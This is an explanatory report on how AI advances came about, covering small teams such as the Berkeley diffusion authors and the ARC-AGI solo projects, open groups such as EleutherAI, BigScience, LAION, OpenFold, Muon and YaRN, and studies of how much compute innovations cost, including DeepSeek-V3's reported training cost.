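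All three authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, but Google supplied the computing through a programme that gave researchers access to its TPU chips. They used the equivalent of about eight GPUs. The small-image model took 10.6 hours to train, and the speeds and step counts in the paper imply nearly 13 days for one of the larger models. They released their code. Developers of image generators soon adopted the method, and by 2024 it had spread to video, protein design, materials and weather forecasting (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, 2024).

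### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

A few people supplied the ideas for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), but carrying them out took many more. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. OpenAI got this result mainly by making an existing design bigger. GPT-3's architecture is very similar to GPT-2's, but it has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many.

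"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, has 31 authors and includes a statement of who did what. According to the statement, Alec Radford first showed that language models can learn from examples in their input, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving. Seven people wrote the large-scale models and the training software, including the methods for splitting a model far too big for one chip across several chips. Others built and ran dozens of tests or filtered the training text, most of which came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Microsoft provided the computer cluster.

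Mistakes are hard to undo at this scale. A bug in the filtering left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and by the time the team found it, retraining would have cost too much. They could only estimate how much the overlap had affected the scores. Three people with the same insight in 2020 could have shown the effect in smaller models, but not built GPT-3. OpenAI published the paper and sold access to the model, but did not release the weights.

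AlphaFold 2, from Google's sister company DeepMind, needed many people to develop the method itself. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table about the sequences and another about pairs of positions, and over 48 blocks it uses each table to revise the other. It also applies the geometric constraint that if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A final module places the amino acids in space, and the whole process is repeated several times, with each result fed back in as input.

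In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein chain was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best group's was 2.8 ångströms. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, 16 times as many cores as Ho and colleagues used. GPT-3 required much more computing, so computing alone doesn't explain the size of the AlphaFold team.

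The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, 19 of them marked as equal contributors, and more than ten worked on the network and its training. When the team removed components one at a time, accuracy usually fell only a little, which suggests that the result came from many improvements that each needed someone with the right expertise. The project also depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971. Experimental biologists had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on one, and AlphaFold 2 relied on their work as AlexNet relied on that of the ImageNet workers. DeepMind later released the code, the weights and a large database of predicted structures.

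### Two recent solo projects

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are a popular target for people without large budgets. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, the only author of her paper, works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. It keeps three things in view: the question x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z. One small network updates the notes six times using all three, then updates the answer using the notes:

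z ← net(x, y, z), six times
y ← net(y, z)

The model repeats this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. During training, it is scored after every round, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has.

Much of this came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a system with 27 million weights that nine other researchers had published a few months earlier. It used two networks running at different speeds, a design its creators justified by analogy with the brain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the system independently and found that most of the benefit came from the repeated rounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological reasoning, merged the two networks into one and trained through a whole cycle of updates instead of using the original's shortcut. Restoring the shortcut lowered her model's accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles from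 87.4 to 56.5 percent. She also read the earlier system's public code and found that it did twice as many passes per training step as it needed, and that the paper had not mentioned the extra passes.

Her Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 percent of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 percent for its predecessor. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version of Grok 4 did twice as well on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison with language models is also uneven, because they are general systems, while her model trains on the puzzles themselves, with about 1,000 altered copies of each, and can do nothing else. Training for ARC took around three days on four H100 chips, and two Canadian research organisations contributed computing and technical help. Other researchers have extended the work, for example in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), but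 their interest does not amount to adoption in leading systems.

Johan Land, working without institutional backing, took almost the opposite approach in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). His system does no training. It sends each puzzle to three closed commercial models and collects up to 29 attempts: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 Preview and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model works from the puzzle as text, in others it works from a picture, and in others it writes a program to solve the puzzle. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts with their reasoning and choose the final guesses.

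On hard puzzles, the models often agree on the same wrong answer. Choosing answers by reading the models' reasoning got seven more correct out of 167 than a majority vote would have. Land also found that detailed instructions on how to think made results worse on the hardest puzzles, and the final prompts contain very little instruction.

On 3 February 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation announced a verified score of 72.9 percent, the highest on its ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-5.2 Pro was next with 54.2 percent. The top result cost 38.99 dollars per puzzle, about twenty times the 1.90 dollars for GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9 percent. The top score comes from a single run, and another might have been higher or lower.

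The lead lasted nine days, until Google reported 84.6 percent for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February. That score left little room on ARC-AGI-2 to distinguish the best systems. The foundation released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7 percent for that model on its standard test setup. Land had predicted that the advantage of combining models would probably shrink as single models improved.

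### The cases compared

| Advance | Authors | Employer | Hardware | Open beforehand | Released afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 2 | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA | Nothing special | Published methods | Paper |
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | University of Toronto | 2 gaming GPUs, 5 to 6 days | ImageNet; published methods | Paper, code |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | Google | 8 P100 GPUs, up to 3.5 days | Translation data; work on attention | Paper, code |
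| Denoising diffusion (2020) | 3 | University of California, Berkeley | TPUs equal to about 8 GPUs, from 10.6 hours | Image datasets; earlier diffusion work | Paper, code |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 5 | Stanford; University at Buffalo | 8 A100 GPUs | Nvidia's attention code | Paper, code |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | OpenAI | Microsoft cluster of V100 GPUs | Common Crawl; published methods | Paper, paid access |
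| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 34 | DeepMind | 128 TPU cores, about 11 days | Protein Data Bank; sequence databases | Paper, code, weights, predicted structures |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 1 | Samsung | 4 H100 GPUs, about 3 days | Predecessor's paper and code; puzzles | Paper, code |
| Land's system (2026) | 1 | None | Paid access to closed models | Puzzles | Paper, code, records of a full run |

Every small group that trained a model could do its main runs on a single machine or its equivalent. That is little computing power by industry standards, though it excludes failed experiments and the cost of the data. Universities employed most of these groups, but companies helped several of them with chips or code.

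These advances relied on open work in different ways. AlexNet needed ImageNet, and FlashAttention and the Tiny Recursive Model built on other people's code. "Long Short-Term Memory" needed little beyond the published literature. The 2026 solo result is weak evidence for open release, because its core was three models whose weights could not be downloaded outside the companies. It depended on paid access, and the companies can raise the price or withdraw a model. It is also harder to call the result one person's work, because AI tools helped design the system and write its code.

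### Failures that leave no record

This section covers these projects because they succeeded. For each one, hundreds of pairs and trios with a plausible idea, similar hardware and the same public data may have failed. Many would have published nothing, so no one can count them. Large projects fail too, but a company that spends millions on a model is more likely to leave some record of it.

A recent count of small teams' successes has the same problem. Empirical Health, a start-up, searched for research papers by 2,271 young companies that had joined Y Combinator, an investment programme for start-ups, since 2023. It found that 20, including itself, had published at one of three major AI conferences or their workshops, and presented this as evidence that small teams can advance the field. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out founders who publish under a university's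 name. But most of the other companies were probably not attempting research, and the search could not identify those that tried and failed. Acceptance also does not show that a paper is a breakthrough.

Jolicoeur-Martineau lists several ideas that made her model worse, and Land describes several abandoned approaches, which should save other people time. Even these failures come from successful projects, written up because the final systems worked well enough. The cases show that one person or a few can still produce a notable result in AI, but they are no basis for estimating the odds for the next group that tries.

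## What groups working in the open have built

Groups that work in public leave a record of their delays and mistakes, and EleutherAI's is one of the fullest. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning.

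### A public copy of GPT-3

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI put together its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 sources into about 886 gigabytes of English text, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code. Models of GPT-2's size performed better when trained on this mixture than on Common Crawl alone. The collection also had a legal weakness because about 12 percent of the mix came from Books3, a set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Books3's host withdrew it in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained, and EleutherAI later built the openly licensed Common Pile.

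Large developers also used the Pile. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists Meta's OPT, a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21, among the models trained on it. AI21 had not disclosed that it used the Pile. Members of the group found out by getting Jurassic-1 to reproduce passages of its training data, and the model's developers confirmed it privately.

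EleutherAI's first models, called GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. The group regarded them as practice and left them on its hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021, and the demand was unexpected. GPT-J, credited to Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, followed in June with 6 billion weights. The group reported that it performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size.

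Google's programme for researchers supplied the chips for all of these. A full-size copy of GPT-3 needed far more computing power, and in January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered to provide it. EleutherAI would not pay, but it would thank CoreWeave publicly and prominently, publish the weights and try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run. A worldwide shortage of GPUs delayed the hardware, and the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

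*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained on 96 A100 chips. The paper's figures for speed and training text imply about two months of continuous running. The model beat the best comparable public model, a smaller one from Meta with 13 billion weights, on 22 of 32 tests, lost on four and tied on the rest. Its larger size gave it an advantage. A programming error had given each layer two separate copies of a component where there should have been one shared copy. The code was public, but nobody noticed the error until training was too far along to restart. Small experiments later suggested that it did no harm.

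### Volunteers with full-time jobs

EleutherAI had no formal membership. According to Phang and colleagues, someone with an idea would usually try it alone, recruit others once it looked promising, and then ask for a share of the donated computing power. Larger projects got their own channels on the server, where anyone could read the discussion and offer help. Some newcomers with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

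Working in the open also had drawbacks, which the group accepted. Volunteers lost interest, or delivered work late or not at all. Other researchers could take an idea from the public channels and publish it without giving credit, and a company with more chips could finish the same experiment sooner.

In its second retrospective, EleutherAI said its "biggest blocker" was that most contributors could not sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week. Its members had produced 28 papers and ten codebases in 18 months, but many core members had left for jobs or start-ups, and two founders, Leahy and Black, had started the company Conjecture. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time on research. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists its backers as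 Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman.

EleutherAI's best-known evidence of what volunteers can do is a 20-billion-parameter model, which they built using donated chips. But the group did not think it could continue without paying salaries.

EleutherAI's aims changed too. By 2023 other organisations were releasing large models, so it no longer had to build them just to have something to study. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia, released that year, for experiments rather than high scores. Its 16 models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with each size trained once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, the team trained every model on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 copies of each model during training. For some sizes, BLOOM, a large open model described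 below, offered as few as eight copies, and OPT offered two.

These copies let a researcher return to a point in training, change the data and train again from there. In one experiment, the team changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7 or 21 percent of training, which reduced the models' gender bias on a test. They also found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect whether a model memorised it.

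EleutherAI now lists its work under four areas: open models and data, evaluation, the study of how a model's behaviour and internal structure develop during training, and safeguards that still work when anyone can download and alter a model.

### BLOOM

The BigScience workshop tried a very different way of building a public GPT-3. It grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the people who ran Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and began in 2021 with a grant of computing time. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to 365 of them, who worked in 30 groups on topics from data and engineering to law and ethics. Anyone could apply to join, but the discussions took place on a private Slack that outsiders could not read.

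The result was BLOOM, released in July 2022 with 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (*BLOOM*, 2022) trained it for about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips, four times as many as EleutherAI had. According to the project's model card, equivalent cloud computing would have cost 2 to 5 million dollars. BLOOM learned from 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, whereas most large models of the time learned mainly from English.

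Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM's performance "competitive", which was only partly true by the end of 2022. That November, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which ran 30 open and closed models through the same tests. The most accurate was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. BLOOM ranked below the original GPT-3 and below OPT, which is about the same size. The tests were almost all in English, which made up only about 30 percent of BLOOM's training text, so they missed much of what the project set out to do. Even so, BLOOM was clearly not a frontier model in the year it came out.

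Bad timing contributed, because BLOOM was already training when researchers at DeepMind showed that large models needed far more text than developers had been giving them. They recommended roughly 20 tokens for each weight, and BLOOM had about two. The team had already fixed the model's size and had the supercomputer for a limited period, so they could add only 25 billion tokens to the planned 341 billion.

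Akiki and colleagues say that significantly fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. BigScience chose a slower approach with more people because it wanted lawyers, linguists and speakers of many languages to shape the project. The project is therefore weak evidence of how many people a large model requires, but it does show that hundreds of volunteers can meet a deadline with help. When agreement came too slowly, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem, and two of its employees acted as programme managers. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without them.

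### Images and proteins

LAION, a German non-profit that began in 2021, built open datasets of captioned images, as EleutherAI had done for text. Earlier that year OpenAI had released the weights of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. OpenAI did not release the 400 million captioned images used to train it. LAION's volunteers collected images and their captions from Common Crawl and used CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs. LAION-5B (2022) contains 5.85 billion pairs, selected from some 50 billion candidates, with links to the images rather than the images themselves. Stability AI paid for some of the computing, and LAION's data was used to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose creators later quarrelled over credit.

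In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The dataset covered billions of images, too many for anyone to check by hand. LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. Outsiders could check the dataset because it was public, but the links had been available for more than a year and a half before the report.

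OpenFold rebuilt AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's release had left out the training code, so other researchers could not retrain the model on new data. In January 2021, two EleutherAI members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, began a replication that grew into a separate community. A team led by Gustaf Ahdritz and Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University built the version that succeeded, and EleutherAI describes its part in that work as minor.

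Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. They released the training code and data, then used them for experiments that DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2 did not allow. They found, as DeepMind's paper had not, that the network still predicted structures surprisingly well when they cut the training set to a small fraction of its size or removed nearly all examples of a common structural element.

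### Muon

Most of the work so far has copied a closed system or supplied tools for research, but a public contest produced a new training method, Muon. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published code that trained a small GPT-2 with 124 million weights in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In 2024 Keller Jordan invited others to reach the same loss faster. Entrants published their code and logs, so anyone with an hour of rented computing could check a record or build on it. By early 2025 the time had fallen to under three minutes.

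Many of the gains came from small adjustments, but in October 2024 Jordan introduced a new optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each weight. The usual choice, AdamW, sets a separate step for every weight according to its recent history. Muon treats all the connections between two layers as a single table of numbers, a matrix W. It first builds up a running total M of the recent directions of improvement, G:

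M ← μM + G

The number μ, slightly below 1, makes older directions fade. Any matrix can be split into a set of separate patterns of change, each with a strength: M = USVᵀ, where U and V hold the patterns and S holds the strengths. Muon keeps the patterns and makes all the strengths roughly equal:

W ← W − η · UVᵀ

Jordan noticed that a few strong patterns usually dominate the updates. He suggested that the weak ones also matter for learning, but that a normal optimizer barely acts on them.

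Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with repeated matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast. Each round changes every strength s in the same way:

s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Suppose two patterns in the matrix have strengths of 10 and 0.1. Muon first scales the matrix so that the strengths become about 1 and 0.01. After five rounds of the formula, both are about 0.7.

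The idea was related to an earlier optimizer, Shampoo (2018), and Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had already pointed out that repeated multiplication could carry it out with little computation. Jordan described Muon in a December 2024 blog post with seven authors, including Bernstein and Newhouse, and did not write a conference paper.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then made the method work at a much larger scale. *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported that weights grew too large in long runs. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and adjusted the step size for matrices of different shapes. The paper estimated that Muon needed about half of AdamW's compute for the same result. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, trained with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. Some attention scores became enormous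 at that size, so the company added another correction that reduces the query and key weights whenever a score passes a limit. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same month.

Muon's savings in large models are uncertain. Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang compared optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), using the infrastructure of the open project Marin. They argued that earlier comparisons had often tuned AdamW badly. When all the optimizers were carefully tuned, Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon still passes the adoption test for a breakthrough, since builders of leading open-weight models chose it, but their choice does not prove that it halves their costs.

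### YaRN

The other new method began on internet forums. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, a technique that EleutherAI adopted early. At position m, pair i turns through an angle of m · θ_i. Some pairs turn fast and help the model distinguish neighbouring words, while others turn slowly and track long distances. A model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens has not been trained on the angles that the slow pairs reach at token 8,000, so its output becomes incoherent.

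In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev suggested dividing every position by a constant. With a constant of 4, token 8,000 gets the angles of token 2,000, which the model was trained on. Researchers at Meta found the same solution independently. But dividing every position also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. Within days Bowen Peng, posting as bloc97 on a Reddit forum for people who run Llama models at home, proposed leaving the fast pairs almost unchanged and slowing mainly the others. This extended a model's range without fine-tuning and with little loss of quality. Other forum members tested the idea and suggested variations.

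That August, Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole combined the results in a paper called *YaRN*. They had links to EleutherAI, the open-source group Nous Research and the University of Geneva. To make the context s times longer, YaRN replaces each rate of turning with

θ_i′ = γ_i · θ_i + (1 − γ_i) · θ_i / s

Here γ_i is 1 for pairs that make more than 32 full turns within the original length, which stay unchanged, 0 for pairs that make less than one turn, and between 0 and 1 for the rest. Another small correction adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention. After a short fine-tuning, Llama 2 could handle 128,000 tokens instead of 4,096. The four reported that YaRN needed a tenth as much training text as earlier methods. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both used it to reach 128,000 tokens.

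### Copies, tools and new methods

| Output | Kind | What it copied or built on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B (2021–22) | Replication | GPT-3 |
| BLOOM (2022) | Replication, in many more languages | GPT-3 |
| OpenFold (2022) | Replication | AlphaFold 2 |
| The Pile (2021) | Infrastructure | Public text, including 14 newly built datasets |
| LAION-5B (2022) | Infrastructure | CLIP and Common Crawl |
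| Pythia (2023) | Infrastructure | The Pile and EleutherAI's training software |
| YaRN (2023) | New method | Rotary positions; forum experiments |
| Muon (2024) | New method | Shampoo; Bernstein and Newhouse's work |

The big efforts mostly produced tools and copies of existing models. The copies came late, with GPT-NeoX-20B appearing 21 months after GPT-3 and BLOOM, the first to match GPT-3's size, after 26. Each depended on chips that belonged to someone else. The copies were still useful to researchers who could not inspect GPT-3, and large companies trained models on the Pile dataset, but none of the language models matched the best closed systems of its time.

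The two new methods, YaRN and Muon, had four and seven authors respectively. Both groups could test their ideas cheaply, YaRN on a model Meta had already paid to train and Muon on one that trains in minutes. Openness mainly helped them work faster, because strangers could try a change the same day and report whether it worked. Although the table omits ideas that led nowhere, it suggests that open work contributes new methods most easily where one person can run a decisive experiment in an afternoon.

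### Who does the work

Even a large open project may depend on a small group. For *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development: The Apache Server* (2000), Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb studied Apache's change logs, problem reports and mailing lists from the late 1990s. Apache was then the most widely used program for serving web pages, and Fielding was one of its founders. Nearly 400 people had contributed code, but 15 of them made 83 percent of the changes and wrote 88 percent of the added lines.

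Repairs were more widely shared. The same 15 people made only 66 percent of the changes that fixed reported problems, and more than 3,000 people reported problems. Mockus and colleagues proposed that a successful open project has a core of no more than 10 to 15 people who write about 80 percent of the new features, a group about ten times larger that fixes faults, and a third group ten times larger still that reports them.

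AI projects seem to have a similar core. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors, but its statement of contributions names one lead developer and one lead scientist, and credits five people with building the training system. BigScience listed 35 "major contributors", about a tenth of the 365 people whose work it could trace and 3 percent of those who registered. These lists do not show how much each person did, so they cannot be compared directly with Apache's 83 percent. BigScience also depended on paid staff at Hugging Face, and counting their work would make the core look even more important.

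The outer groups probably have less to do in AI, at least while a large model is training. An Apache user who found a fault could send in a correction, and the next version would include it. A fault in a training run may be impossible to correct without starting again, as the GPT-NeoX team found with its duplicated component. Outsiders can contribute more before training, by finding data in languages that the core group doesn't speak, or afterwards, by testing the finished model. They had a larger role in the Muon contest because the runs were short enough for a correction to go into the next one within minutes.

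## What an idea costs to find and what it costs to scale up

Testing a change for YaRN or Muon could take just an afternoon, whereas training BLOOM took months on a supercomputer. This suggests that finding an idea costs much less than using it at full size. Data on past discoveries mostly support this, but they also show that discovery is getting more expensive. Some ideas also look unimpressive until someone tries them in a model that few groups could afford to train.

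### The cost of 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed the 36 pre-training techniques used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each technique, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model trained for that paper, including those used only for comparison. He chose techniques for their use in later systems, not their citations, so all of them pass the adoption test for a breakthrough, although many are small refinements.

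Some techniques need many chips for a few minutes, so Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that a team's chips could perform together. The last column below converts some of his totals into time on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Innovation | Purpose | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Time on one modern chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
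| AdamW (2018) | Sets the step for each weight | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | Negligible, but needs many chips at once |

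Training all the models in the transformer paper would take one H100 little more than a day. ZeRO used almost no compute in total, but its developers had hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Many of these produce the same mathematical result faster, so a few trial passes are enough to test them.

Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute. He found that about half of the innovations required no more compute than training GPT-2 did in 2019, and that about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The share of innovations possible under such limits may be even higher, because a team could run smaller experiments or use slower hardware for longer.

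Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median for these innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost about 1.4 million dollars on chips that rent for 2 dollars an hour. A well-funded start-up could pay that for one idea, but few university groups could.

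The most serious gap in the catalogue is failed experiments. Barnett counted only experiments that appear in the published papers, so a team that tried nine ideas before one worked may have used ten times as much compute as its paper shows. The catalogue also excludes work on an idea after its first paper. Muon, which neither of the two models used, illustrates how much compute that can leave out. A three-minute run in Keller Jordan's contest took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To test Muon at a useful size, Moonshot AI trained a model on 5.7 trillion tokens, with about 3 billion weights used for each token. That took about 10²³ FLOP, more than 150,000 times as much.

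Another limit is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best methods private, and those may have taken more computing to find. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, had invented five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3. His totals are a lower bound on the computing the teams used, but the discoveries could have required less, because people with less computing would probably have abandoned bad experiments sooner.

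### Gains that grow with compute

The catalogue gives every innovation the same weight, but a few seem to account for most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where the savings in training compute came from. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that, because of better methods, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute that a developer in 2012 would have needed to train a language model to the same performance.

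Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for untested techniques, such as better training data, the total factor stayed below 100.

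That leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained. The team's answer is that some changes save more as compute increases. The loss of a well-trained model falls with compute C roughly as

L = E + a · C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Suppose a newer method follows the same kind of curve with its own constants, b and β. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times less compute the newer method needs:

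saving = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The saving is the same at every size if α and β are equal, and grows with C if β is larger. If α is three quarters of β, for instance, the saving is proportional to C^(1/4), so 10,000 times as much compute makes it ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared LSTMs with transformers. The transformer's advantage was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. The later transformer refinements they tested showed almost no such growth.

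They also found that the way developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text changes with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers whose advice came too late for BLOOM recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. With 100 times as much compute, OpenAI's rule gives a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text, while DeepMind's gives ten times as much of each. The two rules produce similar results for small models, but the difference increases as models grow.

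Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's curves give a total saving of 3,360. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better balance between weights and text 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the gains. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 91 percent.

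The largest model the team trained had 29 million weights. At 20 tokens per weight, training it takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates the fitted curves five orders of magnitude beyond that, to much larger LSTMs. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team made the difference between the exponents 25 percent larger or smaller. The exact percentage is less certain than the general finding that large savings depend on large compute.

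Gundlach and colleagues infer that developers with the most compute have gained the most from better methods, but this doesn't mean that only those developers could have found them. Eight people were able to discover the transformer on one machine because it already beat the alternatives at that size. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion weights, to establish the better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Later studies attributed OpenAI's earlier mistake about this balance partly to experiments on models that were too small, so small experiments can mislead even a rich laboratory.

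Multi-query attention shows how a benefit can go unnoticed in a small model. A language model writes one token at a time and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. A transformer runs attention in several parallel copies, called heads, and each head normally has its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, proposed that all the heads share a single set. In his tests, the model wrote much faster but lost a little quality.

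This matters more in larger models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads and stores about 37 kilobytes per token, or 38 megabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens. Sharing reduces that to about 3 megabytes, a difference that hardly matters on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads and stores 9.7 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Sharing would reduce that to 0.1 gigabytes, so the same chips could serve many more users at once. A researcher who compared only the losses of two small models would have seen the drawback of Shazeer's idea and missed its value. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, used a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values, but only in its larger versions.

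Multi-query attention saves memory and time when a model is running, so it falls outside Gundlach's measure, which covers training. With either kind of improvement, a small group may discard a good idea because its test was too small. Arithmetic like that above can sometimes avoid this problem, since it predicts the saving in GPT-3 without training the model. A small test can also make an idea look better than it will be at scale. Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW, for example, shrank as the models grew.

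### What DeepSeek-V3's 6 million dollars paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had cost 5.576 million dollars. Many people took this as proof that small organisations could now afford to train a frontier model. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000. Fine-tuning took 5,000 hours, or 10,000 dollars at the assumed price.

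DeepSeek's technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about 60 million dollars at an assumed 30,000 dollars each. The reported cost is a fair estimate of what another company would pay to repeat the final run if it already had the recipe, the data and engineers who could keep the cluster running. It gives little indication of what DeepSeek spent to reach that point.

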